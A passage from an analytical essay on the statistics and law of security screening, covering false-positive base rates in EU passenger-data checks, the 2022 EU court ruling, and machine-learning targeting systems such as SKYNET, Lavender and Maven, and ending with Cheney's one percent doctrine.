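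The individual cases that national authorities supplied are better evidence. In one, a rule written after the arrest of other smugglers flagged an unknown passenger carrying four kilograms of heroin. In another, a rule flagged someone as possibly travelling to a terrorist training camp. Analysts found that the person had made repeated trips to the same place and had tried to hide the destination, and the authorities later confirmed that the person belonged to a violent extremist organisation. So rules can identify people who are on no list, sometimes in terrorism cases. But the authorities chose these examples, and the Commission conceded that the national statistics were too inconsistent for hard quantitative analysis.

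### Why most flags must be wrong when offenders are rare

As with the museum scanner, a high share of false flags need not mean that the software is bad. Let *b* be the base rate of offenders among passengers, *s* the share of offenders whom the test flags, and *f* the share of harmless passengers whom it flags by mistake. Then:

Share of flags that are right = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

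During the debate over passenger data, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, published an example in which a system flags 10,098 people, of whom 99 are terrorists, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. A test that is right 99 percent of the time gives this result if it screens a million people, including 100 terrorists. It catches 99 of the terrorists and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. The table applies the same test to a million passengers at three base rates.

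| Offenders per million | Offenders flagged | Harmless passengers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 1 | about 1 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Catching more offenders barely raises the share of flags that are right. Even if the test in the middle row caught all 100 terrorists, only about 1 percent of its flags would be right. The false-positive rate, *f*, matters more, because when offenders are rare, most flags are wrong unless *f* is about as low as the base rate or lower. EDRi's article concludes that greater accuracy cannot solve this problem, which is too strong. Half the flags in the middle row would be right if false alarms fell a hundredfold, from 1 in 100 harmless passengers to about 1 in 10,000, but that would be hard to achieve with booking data.

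The European figures fit this pattern. Even if everyone whom the units passed on in 2019 was an offender and the software missed nobody, it would have wrongly flagged 4,800 of every 998,900 harmless passengers, or about 0.5 percent. Software that correctly ignored 99.5 percent of harmless people would therefore still have been wrong in four flags out of five. The result is far worse for terrorism. If one passenger in a million is a terrorist and neither the software nor the reviewer ever misses one, then at the 2019 rates only one in 5,900 flagged passengers would be a terrorist, and only one in 1,100 of those whose files went to the authorities.

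Human review can make flags considerably more reliable, because it is a second test of a group in which offenders are more common. If a reviewer who is also right 99 percent of the time examines the 10,098 people in EDRi's example, about 98 terrorists and 100 harmless people remain, so about half the remaining flags are right. The calculation holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. An officer who rereads the same booking with the same rule in mind will tend to repeat the software's errors. Looking up the passenger's earlier journeys gives the officer new information, as the analysts had in the training-camp case.

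EDRi's article also argues that the passenger data system protects neither security nor privacy, but the arithmetic doesn't establish this. In its example, a flagged passenger is about 98 times as likely to be a terrorist as one chosen at random. Someone weighing expected loss might well spend ten minutes of an analyst's time on a 1 in 102 chance, though the same chance would not justify an arrest. For most wrongly flagged passengers, an official reads their booking and drops the match, usually without their knowing, which is a much smaller intrusion than questioning or detention.

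### What the court demanded of the rules

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged Belgium's version of the law in July 2017. Belgium's Constitutional Court then sent ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation*. The EU court answered in June 2022 in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022). The judges called the scheme a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance regime and found that it seriously interferes with private life and data protection. They still upheld it because they thought they could interpret its provisions narrowly enough to limit the interference to what is strictly necessary.

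The judges did not think the error rate made the system unsuitable. They accepted that missed offenders and a "fairly substantial" number of false positives limit its usefulness. But they noted that it had already identified some passengers who presented a risk, and so contributed to the fight against terrorism and serious crime. They added that, with so many false matches, its suitability depends mainly on how well people check the results.

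This is an easy test to pass, since almost any system that flags enough travellers will sometimes flag an offender. The judges set no share of wrong flags at which the system would become unsuitable. On this part of the reasoning, a different share might not have changed the outcome, which is a feature of permission based on possibility instead of probability. The judges were much stricter about how the authorities choose whom to flag.

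The directive requires the units to look for people who "may be involved" in an offence, which taken literally could mean anyone. The Court of Justice ruled that the criteria must single out individuals who might be reasonably suspected, and suggested that units look for ways of preparing and making journeys that police findings and experience connect with crime. The criteria must also include circumstances that count in the passenger's favour. The e-Borders team made this kind of correction when it stopped flagging injured skiers. Units must review their criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives.

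The directive already prohibited criteria based on race, ethnic origin, religion and several other characteristics. The judges extended the ban to neutrally worded criteria that put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. A search for "the British citizen of Pakistani origin" would clearly be prohibited, and a rule about long stays in Pakistan would probably be open to challenge.

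Reviewers must also use objective criteria and keep records, and they must drop a match if it gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion. The judges did not attach a probability to "reasonable suspicion", but the low base rate of terrorism could make it a demanding standard. If only one in a hundred flags from a terrorism rule is correct, the flag alone is a poor basis for suspecting anyone, and the reviewer needs to find other grounds.

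### Why self-learning systems are out

The judges gave two reasons for excluding machine learning that changes the assessment criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. First, the criteria must be "pre-determined", and if software revises its own rules as new bookings arrive, nobody has determined them in advance. Second, if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, a reviewer can't properly check it and a passenger can't effectively challenge it in court, for instance by showing that it discriminates.

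It is less clear whether the ruling excludes a model that engineers train once, freeze and submit to officials for approval. The first reason would not exclude it, because the model would not be changing itself. The second still might, because a frozen model can be just as hard to explain. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, describes the passage as aimed at limiting self-learning algorithms, which is a more cautious reading than treating it as a ban on all machine learning.

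Under this ruling, officials may still use Amoore's mobile norm, but a person has to make or review each change to it. Amoore had doubted that privacy law could address the harm done when the team writes the rules, but the judges did address it, at least in principle, by applying privacy and discrimination law. A court reviewing a decision about a passenger must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where there is a threat to state security. That exception could matter most in terrorism cases, where the evidence behind a rule is likely to be weakest.

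### A real threat for internal flights only

Member states may extend the system to flights within the EU. In 2016 they justified their plan to do so by citing the security situation in Europe, and by 2020 all but one had told the Commission that they were collecting data on these flights. Some authorities later reported that internal flights produced more matches than external ones, although a match does not confirm that a passenger is an offender.

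The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a state may screen all its flights within the EU only if it has solid grounds to believe it faces a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A court or independent body must be able to review that decision, and the measure must have a time limit, which the state can extend if the threat persists. Without such grounds, the state may screen only particular routes, travel patterns or airports for which it has specific indications, and must keep that choice under review. The same limit applies to other forms of transport within the EU, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

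The ruling comes close to establishing what evidence would end a measure. A government can no longer screen everyone flying from Rome to Paris merely because one of them could be a terrorist. The word "foreseeable" gives governments some discretion, and one that wants to renew the measure will often find a threat to cite, but it must present its grounds to somebody who can reject them.

The judges required no such threat for flights between the EU and the rest of the world. They reasoned that the purpose is to find dangerous people among all passengers, and that offenders could avoid the checks if the authorities exempted some groups or places of origin. This argument is serious, because a smuggler who learns that one route is exempt can switch to it. But it sets no clear limit on screening, since it would apply equally to internal flights, and it justifies screening people about whom the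 authorities know nothing suspicious. EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the directive had survived.

Few attackers are known, so the ruling's requirement to rely on findings and experience should improve smuggling rules more than terrorism rules. Officials who applied it strictly would have to abandon some terrorism rules. A critic of possibilistic reasoning would welcome that, but someone who thinks ignorance can justify precaution would reply that a new kind of attacker will, by definition, not match past experience.

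### National laws and the travel authorisation system

The judgment left national governments with much to change. Besides the near-universal screening of internal flights, the 2020 review had found four states that allowed the use of passenger data for national security in general. The judges held that national law may not add to the directive's list of purposes. The review had also found four states that had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria.

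According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the ruling also limits how long passenger records can be kept, to six months in ordinary cases. The European Commission had defended keeping everyone's records for five years, partly on the grounds that analysts need to know what normal travel looks like before they can recognise abnormal travel and correct rules that flag the wrong people. Its public page on the system, *Passenger name record (PNR)*, still gives five years as the deadline for deleting the data.

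The EU is also preparing to apply screening rules before people travel. Under the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), visitors who need no visa, including British citizens, will fill in an online form and pay €20 for permission to visit 30 European countries. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets the risk indicators and screening rules, which cover security, illegal immigration and high epidemic risks. A traveller who is wrongly flagged could be refused authorisation and be unable to make the trip.

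The law requires these indicators to be targeted and proportionate. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, a fundamental rights board that advises Frontex lists nationality and country or city of residence among the prohibited indicators, because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The board gives the example of Detroit, where about 80 percent of residents are Black. A rule that flagged people from Detroit would mainly affect Black travellers, even if the system never recorded race.

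The board's objection does not depend on whether the rule is accurate. If visitors from one country overstayed more often than others, an official reasoning purely from frequencies would want to use nationality, and the rule might well reduce false flags. The board would still reject it because nationality would serve as a stand-in for race or ethnic origin, which could make the rule unfair even if evidence made it less arbitrary.

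Nobody can yet count the system's errors because it has not started. Officials had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026 and make it compulsory in early 2027, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that the EU had postponed it indefinitely. Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date in mid-October and attributed the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new electronic register of border crossings.

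## Machine-learning systems that select people and targets

The European ruling on passenger data does not bind intelligence agencies and armies, which have used machine-learning software to select people to watch and sites to attack. Three such systems are publicly documented. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built SKYNET to find al-Qaeda's couriers from phone records, the Israeli army used Lavender in Gaza, and American forces used Maven in the 2026 war on Iran.

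### From labelled examples to an action

A classifier is a program that sorts new cases into groups after learning from examples that people have labelled. To build one that identifies couriers, engineers collect the phone records of some known couriers and of many other people. They choose features, which are measurable facts such as how many calls a phone receives or how often it moves between cities. A learning algorithm finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups, and the resulting program gives each new phone a score, often between 0 and 1. Somebody sets a threshold, and the authority watches, questions or attacks the people who score above it. People wrote the rules used at the British border, whereas a classifier's learning algorithm calculates how much each feature counts, though people still choose the labels, the features, the threshold and the action.

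A score of 0.8 looks like an 80 percent chance, but it need not be one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers train a classifier on 1,000 couriers and 1,000 other people, and that in this mixture 80 percent of the phones scoring 0.8 belong to couriers. Those are odds of 4 to 1. In the country as a whole, only one phone in 10,000 belongs to a courier. The correction is:

Real odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of a courier in the population / odds of a courier in the training data)

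This gives 4 × (1/9,999), so a phone that scores 0.8 has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being a courier's. The score may still rank phones well, since a phone at 0.8 is more likely to be a courier's than one at 0.3. But it is not calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often the events happen. Engineers can recalibrate a classifier only if they know the true outcomes for people like those it will screen.

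The threshold determines which mistakes the authority makes. In the next example, also invented, the classifier screens 100,000 people, of whom 100 are threats.

| Threshold | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 40 | 500 | about 1 in 9 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 10 | 5,000 | about 1 in 57 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 catches 30 more threats and flags 470 more harmless people, or about 16 for each threat. Lowering it again to 0.50 catches another 30 threats but flags 150 harmless people for each one. If the response is a £20 records check, this second step costs about £3,000 per threat found, which may be worth paying, but if the response is a missile, it would kill 150 innocent people per threat. An authority that uses the same scores for a different action therefore has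 to set the threshold again.

### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The main evidence about SKYNET is the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated June 2012 that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The agency's analysts asked whether they could use couriers' phones to find other people who used phones in similar ways. They had seven known pairs of phone number and SIM card. They scanned about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan, and measured 80 features of each phone's calls and travel.

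The analysts left out each of the seven pairs in turn, trained the classifier on the other six, and checked how highly it ranked the omitted pair. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones drawn at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. They reported what share of these phones the classifier would wrongly flag at a threshold that missed half the couriers. A simple method, which measured how far each phone was from the couriers' average, wrongly flagged 20 percent at best. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did far better, and improved again when the analysts added examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

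| Method | Harmless phones flagged, with half the couriers missed | The same rate applied to 55 million phones | Phones already under surveillance among the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 expected |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, with added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

An agency that reasoned only from possibility would have had no use for these error rates, and it could hardly have accepted missing half the couriers. But the rates are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Finding four couriers out of seven is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. The extra examples are also partly circular, because the analysts kept only numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and travel was part of what they wanted the classifier to recognise. The added examples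 made the results slightly worse on another of the analysts' measures, which was based on how near the top of the list the held-out couriers came.

As with passenger screening, most flags would still be wrong. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to undiscovered couriers and the classifier found half of them, about one flag in 90 would be right at the best error rate, and about one in 2,000 at an error rate of 0.18 percent.

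The analysts also tested SKYNET on the full population by counting how many of its top 500 phones the NSA was already watching. There were 21, about 33 times as many as chance would produce. The analysts called the results preliminary but took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The overlap shows that SKYNET's selections partly matched earlier suspicions, which may have been wrong. The other 479 phones could have been new discoveries or mistakes. The analysts presented those with interesting travel patterns as discoveries, so a phone could count in SKYNET's favour whether or not the agency had already suspected its owner.

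One of the highest scores belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan told The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, that this was "absolutely" untrue, and the reporters found no evidence for it in the presentation. The classifier may have measured his behaviour correctly, since a journalist who covers al-Qaeda travels to some of the same cities as its couriers. If Zaidan's denial is true, the mistake was to infer his role from his movements. He seems to have been on a watch list already, so checking that list would have appeared to confirm the label.

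The Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a much graver allegation by critics, who link the slides to a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, that "we kill people based on metadata". Hayden's remark shows that phone records contributed to some killings, but the slides don't connect a SKYNET score to any strike. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that nobody outside the agency knows whether it later refined or abandoned the program. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions.

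In a narrower criticism quoted by ZME Science, the statistician Patrick Ball said the results were worthless if the analysts had tested the classifier on the records they used to train it. The slides show that the analysts held out each courier pair, which partly addresses his criticism. But one courier may use two phones, so the analysts would have needed to hold out all of a person's phones together. The slides do not give the number of people behind the seven pairs.

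### Suspicion for being unlike other people

SKYNET looked for people who resembled known couriers. When there are no known cases to learn from, an agency can look for anomalies instead. A clustering program groups people whose data are similar, and analysts then investigate whoever fits no group. In *The (Big) Data-security assemblage*, Aradau and Blanke (2015) examined the security agencies' claim that such methods find unknown terrorists if they have enough data, and argued that it goes against what computer scientists know about their own methods.

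Their example comes from a data-mining textbook. Analysts who track a billion people for 1,000 days treat two people as suspicious if they stay in the same hotel on the same day, twice. In the textbook's model, no one is plotting anything, and everyone spends one day in a hundred at one of 100,000 hotels, chosen at random. The chance that two given people are both in a hotel on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that they are both in the same hotel is 1 in a billion. The chance that this happens on both of two given days is one in a billion billion. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of people and 500,000 pairs of days, and multiplying the three numbers gives about 250,000 pairs who look suspicious by coincidence.

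Tracking people for 2,000 days would produce about a million such pairs, which supports Aradau and Blanke's point that collecting more data can mean more false positives, but only if the rule stays the same. If analysts required three shared days instead of two, the expected number of accidental pairs over 1,000 days would fall from 250,000 to less than one, but they would miss plotters who met only twice. A stricter rule would also not remove the couples, colleagues and airline crews who stay together in real hotels for ordinary reasons.

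Anomaly detection has a further weakness when agencies flag a fixed share of people. The most unusual 0.1 percent of 55 million phones is always 55,000 phones, even in a country with no terrorists. Aradau and Blanke add that somebody has to decide which kinds of unusual behaviour matter. They conclude that these methods are better at supporting an analyst's existing suspicion than at finding new suspects, and are poor at clearing anyone.

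Aradau, in *The signature of security*, takes the criticism further by comparing such reasoning to astrology. She argues that agencies derive both the normal and the abnormal from the same data, so almost any resemblance can become a sign of danger, from encrypted messages to a one-way plane ticket. On her account, the system also absorbs its errors, which are not treated as evidence against it. The comparison is unfair to SKYNET's analysts, who held out known cases and reported how often their method failed, which astrologers do not do. It fits better where an agency treats every unexplained oddity as a lead and never records which leads came to nothing.

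### Lavender and the reported 10 percent

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the investigation, the Israeli army used a machine-learning system to mark suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad for assassination. Abraham's sources said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, a figure Democracy Now! repeated when it interviewed him. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the sources' claims.

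According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, engineers trained Lavender on information about known operatives, and it looked for the same features in the general population. It rated people from 1 to 100, and a high rating made someone a potential target. One source told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on how high a rating officers required. Another objected that the training data had included civil defence workers, which would have taught the system to treat people like them as fighters.

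According to Ynetnews, the sources said that an intelligence unit checked a random sample and found the system 90 percent accurate, and that the army then approved its extensive use. The figure makes sense only as a share of the people Lavender marked, because wrongly marking 10 percent of all civilians in Gaza, where more than two million people lived, would have produced a list of more than 200,000 names. On that reading, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not members of either group.

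The true error rate could be higher. If the officers who checked the sample used the same loose definition of an operative as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct match. The measured rate would also apply only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample. If the army later lowered the threshold to get more names, the additional people would on average have been less likely to be fighters.

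Officers could have caught mistakes by reviewing each name, but a source in the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024) described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch some errors, such as when a man had given his phone to his sister, but it would not distinguish a fighter from a male civil defence worker. The European judges required reviewers to have their own grounds for suspicion, but by this account the Israeli officers did not need any.

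The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) rejects this account and calls the claim that its systems select targets autonomously "completely false". In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and says that nobody may rely on it alone to identify a target. According to the army, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must assess the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

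The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. The army describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did under pressure early in the war. Even a 20-second check would formally keep a human in charge. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and what other evidence they used, could settle much of the dispute. The army says its tools reduce mistakes, but its statement includes neither this information nor an error rate.

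If the sources are right, the army waited for the sample before approving wide use, so the 10 percent figure had some influence on the decision. Under a possibilistic licence, the figure would have made no difference. Nobody has reported what result would have led the army to refuse. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the army seems to have treated the errors as tolerable and finds no sign of a process for correcting the model in use. A Washington Post investigation carried by NZ Herald reports an argument that automation changed the decision itself by making it easy to produce long lists that included low-level militants.

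The error rate also leaves out most of the harm to others. Democracy Now! describes a second system, "Where's Daddy?", that tracked people on the list so that the army could strike them at home at night. If a strike killed a correctly identified fighter's children, the error rate would not count them. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the army stopped its usual damage assessments after strikes on low-ranking people whom the software had marked. If so, officers often did not learn whom they had killed, and nobody could check the 10 percent figure against the results of the strikes.

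### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, a military system made by the American company Palantir, uses AI to help find and choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate shows how many separate decisions people had to review, but not how long anyone spent on a particular target, since many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets months earlier.

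On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The evidence so far points to failures at several stages, although public discussion has often treated the cause as either human error or machine error.

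*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline mentions only AI, but the officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. A program can analyse an old image correctly and still recommend a building as a target after its use has changed, and a person looking at the same image could make the same mistake.

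People also had to approve the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose AI model Claude was reportedly running in Maven at the time, said more generally that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). Neither statement is a finding of the inquiry, and neither shows whether that person had the time, staff or current imagery to notice that the target was a school. Newsweek's report that officials ignored warnings suggests that some of the necessary information was available.

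The software's role is the least clear. EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site. Palantir replies, in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both could be true if Maven worked as designed on bad data. Even then, the design would be open to question, because software that recommends targets could warn users when the evidence behind one is old. Amodei said he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any. Unless the company that supplied the model can find out, it can't correct the model.

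In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer called the strike an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare. Investigators could test that view by asking whether analysts with current imagery or another hour would have rejected the target. But the official inquiry moved slowly. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said military leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such an event. Members of Congress were demanding the inquiry's results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 26 November, according to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not released them.

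The Minab strike became known because the victims were children and the building was recognisably a school. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse, or on a house whose male occupants were not fighters, might never attract an inquiry. One known error among more than 1,000 targets is therefore a minimum and can't be used to estimate Maven's error rate. Estimating the rate would require reviewing a random sample of the strikes, including those nobody complained about.

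### Amoore's later argument and the statistical reply

Amoore's early work concerned rules that people wrote in advance. In *Securing with algorithms*, Amoore and the literary scholar Rita Raley (2017) argue that learning systems go further, because they find their own patterns and so generate the threats and targets that they then detect. The analyst who sees the result has no meaningful access to the process behind it. Amoore and Raley also stress how many human choices the software contains, such as the training data, the sensitivity of the threshold and the way engineers verified the model. This extends Amoore's earlier point about border officers who read flags, and it leads Amoore and Raley to doubt that adding a "human in the loop" restores responsibility.

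Amoore's book *Cloud Ethics* (2020) develops this into an argument about doubt. A learning system can interpret its data in many ways, but it reduces these to a single output that somebody can act on, which hides the uncertainty. She regards an algorithm's apparent lapses as products of its ordinary reasoning, so she expects little from demands to open the code or remove the faulty cases. This resembles her earlier claim that data derivatives cannot be wrong on their own terms.

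The statistical reply is that a classifier is easier to test than the judgement it replaces. Nobody could measure how often a customs officer's hunches were wrong, but the NSA's analysts measured their classifier's false alarms to a thousandth of a percent. Aradau and Blanke, who do not defend the agencies, also insist that these methods are probabilistic. A classifier with a threshold leaves most possible threats unflagged. An authority that acted on whatever it could not rule out would have to set the threshold at zero and flag everybody.

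SKYNET fits neither side perfectly. Analysts supplied seven couriers and asked for more like them, so the machine did not invent its targets. But Amoore and Raley are right that the error rates depended on human choices that the rates do not show, especially the decision to count certain phones as couriers' phones. A low error rate measured against doubtful labels shows only that the software can reproduce those labels, including any mistakes in them.

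The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether anyone checks outcomes, and what they compare them with. Checking is fairly easy for some uses. *Algorithmic States of Exception* (McQuillan, 2015) describes a "heat list" of 420 people whom a Chicago police analysis identified as likely to be involved in a shooting. A police commander visited them to warn them, and one man feared that his neighbours would take him for an informer. McQuillan objects that officers were acting on correlations they could not explain. But shootings are recorded, so anyone with the list could count how many of the 420 were later involved in one, compare them with similar people who were not visited, and weigh the result against the harm the visits did.

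Targeted killing makes checking much harder, because the strike can destroy the evidence and the dead person cannot contest the label. After the SKYNET disclosures, the blog emptywheel argued that American intelligence agencies should have to account for the unidentified men whom drones kill. If an agency assumes that these men were militants, each death seems to confirm the score that led to it. Amoore's description is then accurate, because the system calculates probabilities but no event can show it was wrong, and an official can treat any high score as permission to act.

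An army could avoid this by testing its software before it strikes. It could draw a random sample of the people marked, mix in others who scored below the threshold, and give the names to analysts who did not know the scores and had hours to spend on each. The analysts would need evidence not used in the scoring, such as captured membership lists. Checking the people below the threshold would show how many fighters the system missed. The army would have to decide beforehand what share of mistakes would make it stop, and repeat the test whenever it moved the threshold or changed the definition of a target.

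## The one percent doctrine and stated probabilities of nuclear terrorism

There has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, so nobody can check a sample of them the way an army can check a sample of its software's targets. Officials still have to decide how much to do about the threat. The best-known rule comes from Dick Cheney, vice president under George W. Bush, who reportedly said that the United States had to treat a one percent chance as a certainty.

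### The briefing in November 2001

The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remark in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, briefed Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, about a campfire meeting in Kandahar, Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda's leaders had talked with Pakistani nuclear experts a few weeks before the September attacks. According to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, Cheney spoke of a "low-probability, high-impact event" that called for a new kind of response. Suskind read out the next lines in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. If there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was not about analysis or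 "finding a preponderance of evidence".

Cheney was talking about the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda, which is larger than the chance of an attack. Even with help, al-Qaeda would have had to obtain the material, build a bomb and deliver it. If one in ten projects with such help ended in an explosion, a one percent chance of help would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack. Cheney also did not say what the response should be. Questioning the scientists would be sensible at one percent or far less, but invading a country would need a much stronger case.

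### What happens when one percent counts as certainty

Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a measure removes, and *C* the cost of the measure, including harm to other people. An official who weighs expected loss acts if:

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Cheney's rule replaces a danger's probability, *p*, with 1 whenever *p* is at least 0.01. That doubles the weight of a danger with a 50 percent chance and multiplies the weight of a one percent danger by a hundred. Cheney did not say what to do about smaller chances, so the invented example below leaves them unchanged.

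| Danger | Probability this year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Loss that counts under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plot | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Major flood | 50% | $100 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Pandemic | 0.9% | $5 trillion | $45 billion | $45 billion |

An official who ranks these threats by expected loss puts the flood first and the nuclear plot last. Under Cheney's rule, the plot comes first and the pandemic last, although the pandemic is almost as likely as the plot and five times as destructive. A measure that removed the nuclear plot entirely would be worth up to $10 billion by expected loss, but up to $1 trillion under the rule.

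The doctrine's answer also depends on how analysts divide up a threat. Suppose two laboratories each have a 0.6 percent chance of helping al-Qaeda. Neither meets the one percent threshold alone, but if analysts assess them as a single threat, the doctrine treats it as a certainty. A government that separately assessed fifty unrelated plots at one percent each, however, would prepare for fifty attacks, although the expected number is 0.5.

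The rule can also contradict itself, as with the museum guard's second bomb. It might call for a war in a country with nuclear weapons, but the war itself might have a one percent chance of letting terrorists seize a weapon, which under the same rule is a reason not to fight. The rule gives a clear answer only if officials apply it to the enemy's plans and not to their own.

Taken literally, the rule still makes the response depend on the probability. If a search that would uncover a weapons project nine times out of ten finds nothing, the probability falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, and officials should stop treating the threat as certain. But Cheney said the matter was "not about our analysis", which suggests that he didn't expect anyone to measure the probability. If "one percent" was a figure of speech for "it could happen", the remark gave officials permission to act on possibility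 alone.

One defence of the rule is that some losses are too great to risk at all. Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing Terrorism through Risk*, describe the war on terror as a form of precaution in which governments try to avoid catastrophe at all costs. If the loss were unlimited, any chance of it, whether one percent or one in a billion, would justify any response, so the one percent threshold would be pointless. The rule is easier to defend as an instruction to planners, because staff tend to set unlikely threats aside and ordering them to plan as if one were real takes few resources.

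### Whether the rule guided policy

Suskind claims that the rule framed American policy for years. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, he says it officially made "mere suspicion" the threshold for action. The evidence for this is weaker than the book's fame suggests. The quotation comes from Suskind's reconstruction of a private meeting. A review in Commonweal says the book shows such scenes from the point of view of Tenet, whose agency was in conflict with Cheney over intelligence. Cheney may well have said it, but better evidence that it governed later decisions would be a directive adopting the rule or a record of officials using it to choose between options.

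The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the obvious test of the one percent doctrine. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) recounts that officials gave the impression of having reliable intelligence about Iraqi weapons when they had circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. If everyone had accepted a one percent chance as enough to justify the invasion, officials would not have needed to exaggerate. They may still have accepted that standard privately and wanted a stronger case for Congress and the public.

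Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, points to a different failing. Senior members of the administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading, and relied on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country. Following Cheney's rule would lead people to neglect the harm of acting, but so would overconfidence. The decision to invade is therefore consistent with the rule, but the rule does not explain it.

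### From one in three billion to more than one in two

Expert estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism fall on both sides of a one percent threshold. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found published estimates of the annual probability ranging from one in three billion, by the political scientist John Mueller, to more than one in two, by the Harvard scholar Graham Allison. Matthew Bunn used a mathematical model to estimate the risk at 29 percent over a decade, or about 3.4 percent a year. Other writers usually quote Allison's forecast as covering ten years, which would make it about 7 percent a year, still some 200 million times Mueller's estimate.

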